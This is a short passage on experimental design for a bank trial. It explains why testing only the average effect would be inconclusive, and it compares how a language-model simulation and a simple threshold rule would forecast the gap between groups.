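Testing only the average effect would have been much weaker. The forecast average is (8 − 4)/2, or 2 points, and its 95% interval would extend about 3 points on either side, so it would be hard to distinguish from no effect. A measured gap of 5 points would also be inconclusive, because its interval would include both zero and 7. The bank would then need more branches or a longer trial.

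A gap near 12 would rule out the reminder explanation but not the simulation, and it might not rule out the threshold rule either. If the rule had forecast the gap as well as the simulation did, the bank could use it in place of the language model, since the rule costs almost nothing to run and anyone can read it.
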